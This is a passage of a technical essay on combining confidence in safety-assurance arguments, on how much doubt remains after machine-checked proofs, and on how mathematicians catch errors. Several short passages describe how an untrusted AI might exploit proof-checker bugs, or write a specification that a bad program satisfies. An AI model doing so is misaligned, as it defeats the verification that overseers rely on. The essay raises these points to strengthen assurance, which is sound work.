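
Bloomfield and Rushby compare their rules on a claim with three subclaims, which have confidences of 0.9, 0.85 and 0.8. For the cumulative rule, they assume a confidence of 0.89 in the second subclaim given the first, and 0.95 in the third given the other two. Now suppose that engineers prove the third subclaim and, for simplicity, treat it as certain.

| Rule | When it fits | Third subclaim at 0.8 | Third subclaim proved |
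|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | The claim needs all three; nothing known about dependence | 0.55 | 0.75 |
| Product | The claim needs all three; they are independent | 0.612 | 0.765 |
| Cumulative | The claim needs all three; conditional confidences known | 0.761 | 0.801 |
| Equal-weight average | Exactly one of three equally weighted situations applies | 0.85 | 0.917 |
| Maximum | Each is enough alone; they rule out the same concerns | 0.9 | 1 |

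The same proof adds 20 points under the sum of doubts and about 7 under the average, because the sum counts the whole 20% doubt about the third subclaim against the claim above and the average counts only a third of it. If the average weighted the subclaims at 50%, 30% and 20%, the proof would add 4 points, raising confidence from 0.865 to 0.905.

The cumulative figure also rises by only 4 points, for another reason. The third subclaim is false in 20% of the scenarios, but in most of these one of the other two is false as well. The proof helps only in the 4% of scenarios where the third subclaim alone is false.

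The table leaves confidence in the other two subclaims unchanged. This is right if the engineers replaced a doubtful component with a new one they could prove correct, since the replacement is not evidence about the rest of the system. If the proof shows that the existing component is correct, it may also be evidence about the others. In the cumulative example, faults tend to occur together, so finding that one part is sound makes the others more likely to be sound. Confidence in all three then becomes 0.761 divided by 0.8, or about 95%.

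### When averaging is right

Suppose the engineers are 90% confident that the tank would survive overfilling and 90% confident that it would survive overheating. If exactly one of these will happen, and each is equally likely, they should be 90% confident that the tank will survive. They can average the two figures because the two events can't both happen.

Over twenty years of use, however, the tank may well overfill on one occasion and overheat on another, so the claim that the pressure never exceeds the limit depends on both protections working. Out of 1,000 scenarios, 100 have a flaw in the protection against overfilling and 100 have a flaw in the protection against overheating. If these are all different scenarios, 200 have a flaw, and confidence that the tank can withstand both hazards is 80%. It reaches 90% only if the flaws always occur together. With unequal confidences, the average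 can be higher than this best case. Confidences of 99% and 81% also average 90%, but the tank cannot be more than 81% likely to withstand both hazards.

Adding a third situation in which both hazards occur at once, as Bloomfield and Rushby recommend, does not solve this. It completes the list of possible emergencies, but a tank can go through several in its lifetime. The weighted average gives the probability that the next emergency will end well, but the claim that every emergency will end well is a conjunction, and the assessors need the probability of that conjunction.

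Bloomfield and Rushby average the confidence in each part even where the claim seems to need every part. In one example, engineers argue that a program is correct because it passed its tests (97%), its specification is right (99%) and the test oracle, which decides whether each output counts as a pass, is right (92%). The average is 96%, but confidence that all three are true can be at most 92%, and it is 88% if they are independent.

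The higher figure could still be defensible as confidence in the program rather than in the argument, because a program may be correct even if its test oracle is faulty. But if the argument has at most a 92% chance of being sound, 96% confidence in the program assumes that the program would be correct at least half the time when the argument is unsound. Nobody has grounds to assume that about code from an untrusted AI. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that their average ignores real dependencies between the three parts, and they then analyse the same example with a Bayesian network, a diagram of conditional probabilities from which software can calculate the combined result.

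Averaging the subclaims in the tank argument has a similar effect. In version two, the four subclaims average 96.5% with equal weights, and multiplying by 98% for the side claim gives 94.5%, which is above the 92% that the tank model allows. The average rises partly because the machine-checked proof, at 99.9%, counts as one of four equal parts, even though a perfect proof cannot correct a bad model of the tank.

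### Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples

Averaging has a longer history in this field. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, Graydon and Holloway (2016) reviewed twelve published techniques for NASA. Five used Bayesian networks, one used weighted averages, and six used Dempster–Shafer theory or related methods, which score belief and uncertainty separately. One of the Bayesian techniques, by Denney, Pai and Habli, calculates confidence that a computation is correct as a weighted average of confidence in its specification and confidence in its proof. Correctness in this sense requires both a sound specification and a sound proof, but near-certainty about the proof could keep the average high even when the specification is doubtful.

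Graydon and Holloway tried to reproduce each technique's worked example and then altered it, keeping the original weights and rules where they could, to see whether the results remained plausible. They found counterexamples to nine of the twelve techniques. Two of the others had no reproducible example, and the last had an example that was unsuitable for variation.

In one counterexample, Graydon and Holloway apply a technique by Ayoub and colleagues that scores how far the evidence is sufficient, insufficient or uncertain. The example system has 21 hazards. Formal verification shows that engineers have eliminated the first 20, and each of these results gets a sufficiency score of 0.8. Fault analysis and testing cover the last hazard. The technique averages over the hazards and gives the whole argument 0.801. Graydon and Holloway then suppose that the proof for hazard 20 is worthless because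 someone gave the theorem prover the wrong premises, and they cut that hazard's score to 0.05. The overall score falls only to 0.765, which the technique still treats as acceptable.

In another variant, all the proofs are valid, but operating records show that the last hazard occurs far more often than the safety limit allows. The score is 0.777, so direct evidence of danger lowers it by less than 0.03. Proofs make this kind of masking easier. Engineers can often divide a verified program into dozens of small lemmas, each almost certain, and an equal-weight average of these and a single poor human judgement will be close to 1.

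The result can also depend on how the engineers list the hazards. Graydon and Holloway combine the first nineteen hazards into one, leaving the system and its evidence unchanged, and report that the score drops from 0.765 to 0.079. However, they appear to have divided by the original 21 hazards instead of the remaining three. Dividing by three gives about 0.555, which is still a large drop when only the grouping of hazards has changed.

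A simpler version of this objection starts with two subclaims, one held with 95% confidence and the other with 50%, which average 72.5%. If the engineers split the first into ten smaller subclaims and give each 95%, the average of all eleven is 90.9%. Bloomfield and Rushby call the example contrived and reply that claims suited to averaging divide naturally. They add that a tenth of a test campaign would justify less confidence than the whole campaign, so the average would change less.

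A better answer is to divide the subclaim's weight among its pieces. If the first subclaim covered half the risk, its ten pieces together still cover half, so each should have a weight of 5%. The result is then 72.5%, as before. Under the partitioned rule, the result doesn't depend on how finely engineers divide a situation, provided that they divide its weight too. The equal-weight average does depend on this, and Graydon and Holloway found that every published example with weights for an argument over hazards used equal weights.

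### Does judging soundness first answer the objection?

Bloomfield and Rushby's main defence is that they calculate confidence only after judging the argument logically sound. Reviewers first look for objections and resolve them, then decide whether each subclaim is true. A subclaim with 5% confidence would fail, and the claims above it would lose their support, so reviewers would not calculate an average.

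This handles the extreme cases well. Bloomfield and Rushby's treatment of side claims also avoids another of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples. In a technique by Zhao and colleagues, confidence that a system is safe depends partly on whether the list of hazards is complete. When confidence in the list falls from 99.9% to 0.1%, confidence in safety falls only from 90.0% to 86.4%. Bloomfield and Rushby multiply by confidence in the side claim, here that the list is complete, instead of averaging it in. If confidence in the combined subclaims is 90%, the same change lowers the result from 89.9% to 0.09%, and the argument would already have failed the logical assessment.

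A pass mark limits how weak any one subclaim can be, but averaging can still hide a moderate weakness. Suppose reviewers accept a subclaim as true when they are at least 90% confident in it. An argument with nineteen subclaims at 99.9% and one at 91% passes, and its equal-weight average is 99.5%. But if the claim needs all twenty subclaims to be true, confidence in the argument can be at most 91%.

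It is even less effective against doubts that build up across subclaims, as in the lottery paradox. Twenty subclaims at 91% confidence would all pass, and their average would be 91%, but if they are independent, the chance that all are true is 15%.

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend the older rules, the product and the sum of doubts, as supplements. Both are highly sensitive to weak subclaims and to large numbers of subclaims, so they indicate where an argument needs more investigation. These rules deserve a larger role when all parts of an argument must be true. Their low results for long arguments are often correct, and the average is higher only because it measures something else.

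No rule for combining numbers could have detected the faulty premises in the theorem prover. The score for that hazard fell to 0.05 because Graydon and Holloway stipulated that the error was known. If nobody had noticed it, reviewers would have given the subclaim a high confidence score, and every rule would have used that score.

### What certain evidence does in other methods

Methods also differ in how much confidence they assign to a claim when the subclaim below it is certain. In Bloomfield and Rushby's method, assessors can reduce confidence for an imperfect inference as well as for a doubtful side claim. In one example, a subclaim has a confidence of 0.8, the inference from it keeps 95% of that, and the side claim has a confidence of 0.9, so confidence in the claim above is 0.8 × 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.684. Proving the subclaim would raise this only to 0.95 × 0.9, or 0.855.

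*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* applies the same principle to a whole argument. It scores belief, disbelief and uncertainty using subjective logic, a form of probabilistic logic. Each link from a premise to a conclusion has two sets of scores, one for if the premise is true and one for if it is false. Different operators combine premises that must all be true, premises of which any one is enough, and separate sources of evidence for the same claim.

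In the worked example, a true premise gives its conclusion a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05, while a false premise gives complete disbelief. Even when all the evidence at the ends of the branches is certain, belief in the top claim is only 0.86, and the remaining 0.14 is uncertainty from the links between premises and conclusions. A proof therefore cannot make up for a poor connection between what it establishes and what the engineers want to conclude. With weaker evidence, including one item with a belief of 0.6 and a disbelief of 0.3, belief in the top claim falls to 0.74. The operators for combining premises and pooling evidence assume that the evidence comes from independent sources. According to the paper, this is often untrue, for example when several measurements use the same dataset.

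Methods like this require many numerical inputs, and engineers may not want to supply them. Diemert, Shortt and Weber (2024), in *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?*, interviewed 19 people who had worked on real cases. Their most common ways of assessing confidence were peer review, searching for objections and comparison with checklists. They preferred qualitative methods and had concerns about numerical ones. The barriers they described included extra work, inadequate guidance and doubts about whether the methods could be trusted. The interviewees came from the researchers' own professional networks, so their views may not be typical.

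Diemert and Weber (2025) designed *Certus*, a small programming language for assessing confidence, partly to meet such concerns. Users describe confidence in words, each of which stands for a range of values with blurred edges. "High", for example, fully covers 0.6 to 0.8 and partly covers values from 0.5 to 0.9. "Certain" is an exception and means exactly 1. For each step, the user writes a rule for deriving confidence in a claim from confidence in its subclaims.

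The effect of a subclaim rated "certain" therefore depends on the rule. Certus's built-in FUSE rule ranks the words from zero to six, averages the ranks and rounds down, so one "certain" subclaim and one "low" subclaim produce "high". That would be a serious mistake if the claim needed both, for the same reason that averaging numbers would be. Another rule in the paper returns "low" if either subclaim is "low", even if the other is "certain".

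Diemert and Weber also show how a rule can limit the confidence that one kind of evidence can justify. In their example of a car's adaptive cruise control, a claim about the software rests on an inspection of the source code. The rule limits confidence in the claim to "high", however confident the engineers are in the inspection, because inspection alone cannot justify "very high" confidence in how the software behaves. An engineer can read such a rule and disagree with it, which is harder with a formula inside a software tool. But the rules in Certus don't have to follow the laws of probability, and Diemert and Weber say that studies are still needed to establish whether its results are trustworthy.

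## How much doubt remains after a step has been machine-checked?

In version two of the tank argument, the machine-checked proof has a doubt of 0.1%. This figure covers only the claim that the code meets the formal specification. The engineers want to know whether the pressure in a steel tank will stay below its limit, and mistakes can also enter the argument before or after the proof.

Bloomfield and Rushby therefore treat a completed verification as one piece of evidence for a claim such as "this source code satisfies this specification". Alongside that claim they want others about the tools and the reasons for trusting them, which people have to judge.

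### From the intention to the running system

| Where doubt enters | How it might happen with the tank | What reduces it |
|---|---|---|
| Requirement | The limit suits cold steel, but the tank runs hot | Hazard analysis |
| Formal statement | It limits the pressure at each sensor reading, but not between readings | Deriving consequences that ought to follow, and some that ought not to |
| Assumptions | Two assumptions about the inflow contradict each other | Finding a case that satisfies all of them |
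| Model of the world | It leaves out heating by the sun | Measurements on the real tank |
| Proof checker | A bug lets it accept a false proof | Small, verified or multiple checkers |
| Object in use | The compiler changes what the program does | Tests on the installed system |

Contradictory assumptions are the least obvious of these mistakes. In standard logic, a contradiction implies every statement. If one assumption in the specification is that the inflow never exceeds 5 litres a second and another implies that it sometimes reaches 6, the checker will accept a proof that any program keeps the pressure down, even a program that never opens a valve. Assumptions can also be consistent but exclude every case that matters. If the specification rules out any inflow, the proof may be valid, but it doesn't apply to a tank in use.

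The five doubts in version two do not match this list exactly. The 5% covers the formal statement and its assumptions, the 8% covers the model, and the 0.1% covers the checker. A badly chosen limit is outside the argument, because the top claim takes the limit as given. The compiler, which translates the source code into machine instructions, has no separate entry. Unless the engineers add one, doubt about the compiler has to go into the 2% for the side claim.

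### Rushby's hazards and their weights

In *Software Verification and System Assurance*, Rushby (2009) asks how an assessor should use a formal verification to judge the probability that software is perfect, meaning it will never fail however long it runs. He identifies three hazards.

The first is that people misunderstood the requirements. Based on aircraft accident and incident reports, Rushby thinks this is the dominant source of failure in safety-critical systems. He leaves it out of his calculation because the programs he has in mind are small safety monitors whose requirements come directly from the safety case, so a mistake in them would discredit the case for the whole system, not only the software.

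The second hazard is that the formalisation is wrong or incomplete. Rushby thinks engineers can eliminate one form of this, inconsistency. They can write definitions in a restricted style that cannot introduce a contradiction, and where they have to state assumptions as axioms, they can exhibit a mathematical structure in which all the axioms hold. A formal statement that is consistent but wrong is harder to deal with. Rushby expects a specification that nobody has analysed mechanically to be no more reliable than a program that nobody has run. Researchers who mechanically analysed a number of specifications in the Z language, some of them industrially significant, found flaws in most.

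His remedy is to challenge the specification. For the tank, engineers might try to prove that the pressure cannot rise when there is no inflow and the valve is open. They might also try to prove that the pressure never changes, which should fail. If the second proof succeeds, something is wrong with the assumptions. Some specifications can also run as programs, so engineers can watch how they behave.

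Incompleteness refers to gaps between the parts of the analysis. Two tools may interpret the same notation differently, or a proof may treat a square root as exact when the computer rounds it. Rushby recommends testing on the real platform even after comprehensive verification, with test cases generated from the most detailed specification.

The third hazard is an unsound tool, one that accepts a proof of something false. Non-specialists tend to worry about this most. The usual defence is to make everything depend on a very small core. The core of the HOL Light prover is about 400 lines long, and a stronger version of HOL Light has proved it sound. (The stronger version is necessary because, by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, a sound prover cannot prove its own soundness.)

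Rushby ranks wrong formalisation as the greatest concern, incompleteness second, and flaws in the verification tool a distant third. All the major verification systems had contained flaws, but he knew of no false result that had reached wider use. If an assessor can tolerate a one in 10,000 probability that the verified software is imperfect, Rushby proposes allotting about one in 100,000 to the tool and the rest to wrong formalisation and incompleteness, which would be 4.5 in 100,000 each if split equally.

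Rushby thinks assessors can justify figures of this order if the challenges and tests are thorough enough. He estimates that about one in 10,000 is feasible for the formal statements, a similar figure for incompleteness, and one in 100,000 or less for the tool. These add up to 2.1 in 10,000, about twice the budget, but the excess hardly matters because the figures are only orders of magnitude. A more serious problem is that the ranking rests on personal experience, and he gives no data for the one in 10,000. Supporting that figure from a track record would require tens of thousands of comparable specifications and some way of learning which were wrong.

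A specification can contain a flaw without undermining the theorem. Other people have found flaws in some of Rushby's own specifications, but none of these invalidated what he had proved, because no proof had relied on the flawed part. A specification is therefore more likely to contain an error than to contain one that affects the proof.

### Where testers found bugs

Two studies looked for faults in software that came with machine-checked proofs. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (2011), Yang, Chen and colleagues wrote Csmith, a tool that generates random C programs. They ran each program through several compilers and looked for crashes and conflicting results. In three years they reported more than 325 previously unknown bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently produced wrong code for others.

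One of these compilers was CompCert, much of which has a machine-checked proof that it preserves the meaning of the program. A compiler's middle end optimises the program. According to the study, as quoted in *a clever way to find compiler bugs* (2019), the middle-end bugs found in all the other compilers were absent from CompCert. The wrong code that the testers found in CompCert's output came from outside the verified part, notably from the front end, which first processes the source code.

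Fonseca and colleagues studied IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified distributed systems in which several computers have to keep their data consistent. They found 16 bugs through code review and testing, according to their abstract, quoted in Jones (2017), *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*. Some of the bugs crashed servers or returned wrong results to clients, and some invalidated the verification's guarantees.

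In *Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, a reply on the same mailing list, Faria (2017) adds that the bugs were in the specifications, the auxiliary tools and the shim layer, which connects the verified program to the network and the operating system. The auxiliary tools include the scripts that start the verifier and report its result, so a bug in them can make a failed verification look like a success. The researchers found no bugs in the verified protocols, although they spent more than eight months searching and looked for protocol bugs in particular.

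This pattern fits Rushby's ranking. Eight months without a bug is good evidence for the verified protocols, though it cannot show that they are free of bugs. The pattern also suggests that a product with a verified core deserves much less confidence than the core. The tank's program reads its sensors and controls its valves through driver software. If the proof does not cover the drivers, they are the tank's equivalent of the shim layer.

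### Formal statements that fall short of their descriptions

AI now writes formal proofs that are too long for anyone to read. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, about packing spheres, took people about 20 person-years. *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) recounts that in 2026, AI at Anthropic produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. The proof is 13 million lines of Lean, the proof language most popular with mathematicians. Readers of such a proof rely on its final statement, so they need to know whether that statement means what they think it means.

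The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example of how easily a formal statement can differ from the intended one. A natural way to write Fermat's Last Theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all natural numbers a, b, c and n with n at least 3. But Lean counts zero as a natural number, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. People would notice this mistake, because nobody could prove the statement. A mistake that makes a statement weaker than intended is more dangerous, because the weaker statement is easier to prove and the checker will accept the proof.

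In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with some Lean code. Among 290 theorems with Lean code, the Xena Project counts around 38, or 13%, where the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra question open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean code is only Corollary 5.4 of the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but a reader who sees Lean code next to a paper may assume that it covers the main theorem.

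Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved* describes a website's audit of its own claims, which used the Xena Project's questions. Six proof checkers accepted all 26 of the site's Lean files, but thirteen statements on its pages went beyond what the files prove. Two files no longer compiled under the newest version of Lean, which shows that a result is tied to a particular version of the tools.

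In both cases, finding the mismatch meant comparing the formal statement with its informal description. The counts measure how often a description claimed more than a correct formal result proved, not how often a translation that looks faithful is subtly wrong. That is harder to measure because somebody first has to notice the error. Still, 13% is more than a thousand times Rushby's one in 10,000. The comparison is not quite fair, because Rushby's figure is for statements that people have deliberately challenged, but it does show how far those challenges would have to lower the error rate to reach his figure.

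The amount people must read varies greatly, even within mathematics. A formal statement of the Hodge conjecture, a problem in geometry, currently takes more than 10,000 lines on top of Mathlib, which does not yet contain the necessary definitions. The company Axiom has a machine-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. Its statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions. The Xena Project had not met anyone who claimed to have carefully checked the definitions for the sporadic groups, the exceptional cases in the list.

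According to the Xena Project, the best evidence that the classification is correctly stated is that Axiom's system proved it. This makes sense for a classification, because if a wrong definition dropped a group from the list, the theorem would probably be false and so impossible to prove. For other kinds of statement, a proof is much weaker evidence that the statement is correctly written.

### How far to trust the checker

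In July 2026, Lean accepted a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which predicts that repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd, always leads to 1. Ramana Kumar had produced the disproof with AI assistance, and it was wrong. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026), by Lean's creator, explains that the kernel, the small part of Lean that checks proofs, failed to examine one part of certain definitions, so it could accept a proof of a contradiction. The developers had a fix ready one hour after receiving a minimal example.

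An independent checker called nanoda, written in a different programming language, had also accepted the disproof. Its developers had already fixed the bug responsible, which was different from the one in Lean's kernel, but the version that accepted Kumar's repository was a week old. The false proof exploited both bugs with one expression, which Lean's kernel never checked and the old nanoda checked incorrectly.

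Paulson (2026), in *Why is it all in the kernel?*, takes this as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers. He knew of no case where one had caught an unsound proof that the main kernel had passed. De Moura draws the opposite lesson, because fooling both checkers took two separate bugs. He also reports that an AI specialised in cybersecurity searched the Lean kernel for further programming mistakes and found several, all of which nanoda caught. These mistakes came from a deliberate search, not from theorems that anyone had believed, but they show that a second checker can catch errors the first would miss.

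How much a second checker helps depends on who wrote the proof. Suppose each of two checkers wrongly accepts one in a million of the odd constructions that might turn up in a proof, and their faults are unrelated. About one in a trillion of these constructions would then fool both. An honest author would meet one only by chance, but an author who is looking for one could succeed if any exist. An untrusted AI may be looking, so a low rate of accidental errors is weak evidence that its proofs are correct. Breitner (2026), in *Riemann con leche*, regards the danger as theoretical so far. He has not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked, but he notes that AI models became very good at finding such bugs during 2026.

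The software around the kernel can mislead people too. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, Ilunga (2026) shows a short, nonsensical proof with the check marks that normally indicate success. A faulty Lean function for cutting up strings caused this, although the kernel's logic was sound. Such tricks are a reason to export a proof as plain data and check it with a separate program.

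Breitner responded to the kernel bugs with a checker that has its own machine-checked proof. De Moura (2026) describes this checker, con-leche, in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*. The proof shows that whatever con-leche accepts has a model in set theory, so con-leche cannot accept a contradiction if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes in the checker and addresses doubts about Lean's logic. The compiler that turns con-leche into a running program could still have a bug, so Breitner had AI translate the checker into another language, Rust, and used a separate tool to prove that the translation, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. To pass both checkers, a false proof would probably need the same bug in two unrelated compilers.

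Some doubt remains. Lean's official kernel checked the proof about the checker con-leche, so that proof depends on the kernel it is meant to back up. The circularity is limited, because a fault in con-leche's algorithm could make it accept a false theorem only if the official kernel had also accepted a false proof that the fault does not exist. Claude, Anthropic's AI, wrote both con-leche and its proof under Breitner's close supervision, so anyone who distrusts Claude should also want the verdict of a checker that Claude did not write, such as nanoda.

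### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

A very large test of these checkers came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, found with Claude, as 17 million lines of Lean. The 1859 hypothesis concerns the zeros of the zeta function, which is closely tied to the distribution of the primes. The next day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified both the statement and the proof as correct.

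The communities checked four things. The formal statement is right, the code compiles, the code proves exactly that statement, and the proof is valid. The formal statement takes only one line of mathematics. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, prints it in full, and in ordinary notation it reads:

for every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

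The negative even numbers are the known "trivial" zeros, and s = 1 is the point where the zeta function becomes infinite. A number theorist can compare this line with a textbook in a minute. The definition of ζ comes from Mathlib, and the evidence that it is correct is unusually good. Loeffler and Stoll published the formal statement in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), more than a year before the proof. They also used their formal theory of zeta and related functions to prove Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which in Rushby's terms challenged the definitions by deriving a result that ought to follow from them.

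To check that the code proved this statement and not a similar one, volunteers wrote a short file that contained the statement without a proof and imported only Mathlib. Two independent tools compared it with Alpöge's theorem and found an exact match. Sutherland also confirmed that the copy of Mathlib used in the proof was byte-for-byte identical to the official one, because an altered definition could have changed the meaning of the statement without changing its wording.

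The proof relies only on Lean's three standard axioms. One makes two statements equal if each implies the other, another is a form of the axiom of choice, and the third concerns quotients, which treat equivalent objects as equal. People have to accept these axioms and the logic in which Lean uses them. Hales cites results from 1997 showing that ordinary set theory can be translated into a logic of Lean's type, and that a version of that logic can be translated back into set theory with extra axioms about very large infinite sets. Doubt about Lean's foundations is therefore close to the doubt mathematicians already accept about set theory.

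Several checkers accepted the exported proof, including Lean's kernel, nanoda and con-leche. Sutherland records that the version of con-leche shipped with Lean had declined the proof because it did not support one kind of definition in it, but a newer version accepted it. Declining a good proof is inconvenient but safe, because it does not cause anyone to rely on a bad proof.

The length of a machine-checked proof adds much less doubt than summing a doubt for each line might suggest. If people had judged each of the 17 million lines with a doubt of one in a million, the doubts would add up to 17, and a bound above 1 guarantees nothing. With a machine check, the lines share a common source of error, because every line is correct if the checker is sound and ran properly. Length matters only indirectly, because a longer proof gives a bug in the checker more chances to let an error through.

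On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that its theorem statements are identical to the original ones and that six kernels accepted it. This version rewrites the same proof, so it does not independently confirm the mathematics. But a false proof that depended on an obscure bug would probably not have survived such drastic rewriting, and people are more likely to study 76,000 lines than 17 million.

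Mathematicians still have plenty to study. Rubinstein's guide to the proof, a 265-page draft written with AI help in the first two days, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen hypotheses stated in classical terms. It proves none of them outright and relies on the Lean code for their proofs. Mathematicians were therefore justified in accepting the theorem before they could explain why it is true.

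### Why a safe system leaves more to judge

People had little left to judge about the statement of the Riemann hypothesis because experts had already written it for other purposes, it was short, and many people had an interest in noticing a mistake. The specification for the tank may be longer, and perhaps only five people will ever read it.

Alpöge and Claude also had no influence over the statement they had to prove. If an AI writes both the tank's program and its specification, it can choose a specification that a bad program meets. Engineers can prevent this by writing the specification first, keeping it fixed, and using a comparison tool to confirm that the finished proof uses exactly the same specification. They will still not know whether they left anything out of the specification.

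A successful proof gives the engineers little reassurance that the specification is complete. An error in the classification of finite simple groups would probably have made the theorem unprovable, but leaving out a safety requirement makes a program easier to verify. If the specification omits the moments between sensor readings, the proof is likely to be easier than it should be. The engineers have to find omissions in other ways, such as asking which accidents the specification would permit.

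The Riemann hypothesis is also purely mathematical. Its definition fully specifies the zeta function, so a proof would not depend on a model of the world that could be wrong, and using the theorem would not depend on a compiler or valve working correctly.

If the engineers reach Rushby's figure, doubt about the specification falls from 5% to 0.01%. The sum of doubts then guarantees at least 88.9% confidence in the argument, up from 83.9%. Most of the remaining doubt is the 8% about the tank model, and reducing it requires measurements on the tank.

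## Must a long chain of human-judged steps be unreliable?

The 8% doubt about the tank model combines doubts about many smaller judgements. For example, engineers choose equations for the flow, estimate how much the sun heats the steel, and copy the wall thickness from a drawing. Suppose the argument for the model needs all of 100 such steps to be correct, and the steps are independent. By the product rule, 99% confidence in each step then gives 36.6% confidence in the chain, and 99.9% gives 90.5%. The engineers' 92% confidence in the model therefore implies about 99.92% confidence in each step, or one error in 1,200, an error rate that few people could show they achieve.

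The same arithmetic applies to mathematical proofs. Avigad (2020), in *Reliability of mathematical inference*, points out that even a short paper can contain hundreds of inferences. If a reader has a 1% chance of misjudging each one, the chance of judging 200 correctly is below 14%, and for 400 it is below 2%. Yet people clearly can tell whether at least some long proofs are correct, so the calculation must leave something out.

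### Hume's regress

The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume draws a more drastic conclusion from human error in *Of scepticism with regard to reason*, part of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. The rules of mathematics are certain, he argues, but the people who apply them make mistakes. Anyone who reaches a conclusion should therefore consider how often their reasoning has gone wrong before, which adds a doubt about the reasoner to any doubt about the subject. But this estimate of their own reliability is also fallible, so it needs a further estimate, and so on forever. Each estimate reduces their confidence, and Hume thinks that nothing finite can survive endless reductions. If people followed reason strictly, he concludes, the result would be "a total extinction of belief".

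The conclusion doesn't follow. If the rounds remove fractions d₁, d₂, d₃ and so on of whatever confidence is left, the share that survives is

(1 − d₁)(1 − d₂)(1 − d₃)…

If every round removes 1% of the remaining confidence, confidence falls towards zero. But if the first round removes 1% and each later round removes a tenth of the previous percentage, the reductions add up to about 1.1%, and more than 98.8% of the original confidence survives infinitely many rounds. As long as no single round removes everything, some confidence survives exactly when the sum of the reductions is finite. Reductions can shrink too slowly for this. If they are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, only 1/(n + 1) of the confidence is left after n rounds, which approaches zero.

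Hume gives no reason to think that the later doubts stay large enough to reduce confidence to nothing, and they don't have to lower it at all. An engineer who is 99% confident in a step may wonder whether the right figure is 98.5% or 99.5%. If both seem equally likely, the average is still 99%.

Hume's own description of mathematicians also counts against the regress. He says their confidence in a proof grows each time they go over it, grows more when their friends approve, and is greatest when the whole learned world agrees. A check that could have found an error and didn't is new evidence for the proof. He also observes that for long accounts, merchants rely on how the accounts are constructed as well as on the accountant's skill. In double-entry bookkeeping, for example, many slips produce two totals that disagree.

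Hume did not expect his argument to stop anyone believing things. He thought that people cannot help forming beliefs, and that doubts have little effect once they are abstract enough to strain the mind. This may explain why people keep their beliefs, but it does not show that they are entitled to them.

### Checking by other mathematicians

In *Social Processes and Proofs of Theorems and Programs* (1979), De Millo, Lipton and Perlis argue that mathematics is reliable because other mathematicians find and correct the errors. Someone with a new proof first explains it to colleagues. If they believe it, the author circulates a draft and then submits it to a journal, where referees read it. Later readers put the proof in their own terms, use the theorem in other proofs and try to generalise it. A false theorem that many people use will probably lead to a contradiction.

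The paper's evidence consists of historical cases, some of which show how slow this process can be. Alfred Kempe's 1879 proof of the four-colour theorem stood for eleven years before Percy Heawood found a fatal flaw. In another case, an American and a Japanese group announced contradictory results about the same topological object. They exchanged proofs, and although each group had strong reason to look for a mistake in the other's proof, neither could find one. A third group then produced a new proof that agreed with the American result. Experts had read the proofs carefully without finding the error, and people knew there was one only because two groups had worked on the same question.

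This kind of checking is also very selective. De Millo and colleagues cite Stanislaw Ulam's estimate that mathematicians publish 200,000 theorems a year, most of which others ignore. The good record of famous theorems is therefore weak evidence about a proof that only its referees have read. The tank argument is more like an ignored theorem, since it may have five readers and nobody will build on it.

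De Millo and colleagues concluded that program verification was bound to fail because nobody would discuss, restate or reuse a long formal verification. A later commentary on *Letter to the Editor*, a 1979 reply to their paper, praises the paper's observations but objects that it attacked a version of verification that only the most naive supporters defended. Their prediction has not held up well. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis the day after its release, although nobody could have read it all. Mathematicians still checked one another's work, but they concentrated on the statement, the definitions and the proof checkers.

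### How mathematicians make errors easier to catch

Avigad defends what philosophers call the standard view, that an informal proof is correct if someone could turn it into a formal derivation. This view seems to make the reliability problem worse, because even a straightforward result in number theory can need thousands of formal inferences, a single wrong one spoils the derivation, and a journal article leaves most of them out. Avigad answers that mathematicians organise proofs so that readers can judge them without checking each inference. He compares this with reading *Pride and Prejudice*, where a reader can reliably describe the characters' motives but not how often the letter "p" appears.

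Part of the method is to give readers less to check. If a proof resembles one they already know, they can concentrate on the differences. If it uses an established theorem, they need to understand only what the theorem states.

Mathematicians also try to make mistakes conspicuous. Avigad recalls a talk in which Jon Borwein showed a sum that a computer had calculated as negative, although every term was zero or more. Borwein saw this as a virtue of the software, because a wrong answer that looks plausible is more dangerous. Similarly, it helps to state a lemma as generally as possible, because a more general statement is easier to refute with a counterexample. The tank engineers could require that, in their model, the inflow minus the outflow always equals the change in the tank's contents. Many wrong equations would fail this test even if every reviewer had missed the error.

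Finally, mathematicians like to have several ways of reaching a result. If three methods each have a 25% chance of failing, and they fail independently, the chance that all three fail is one in 64.

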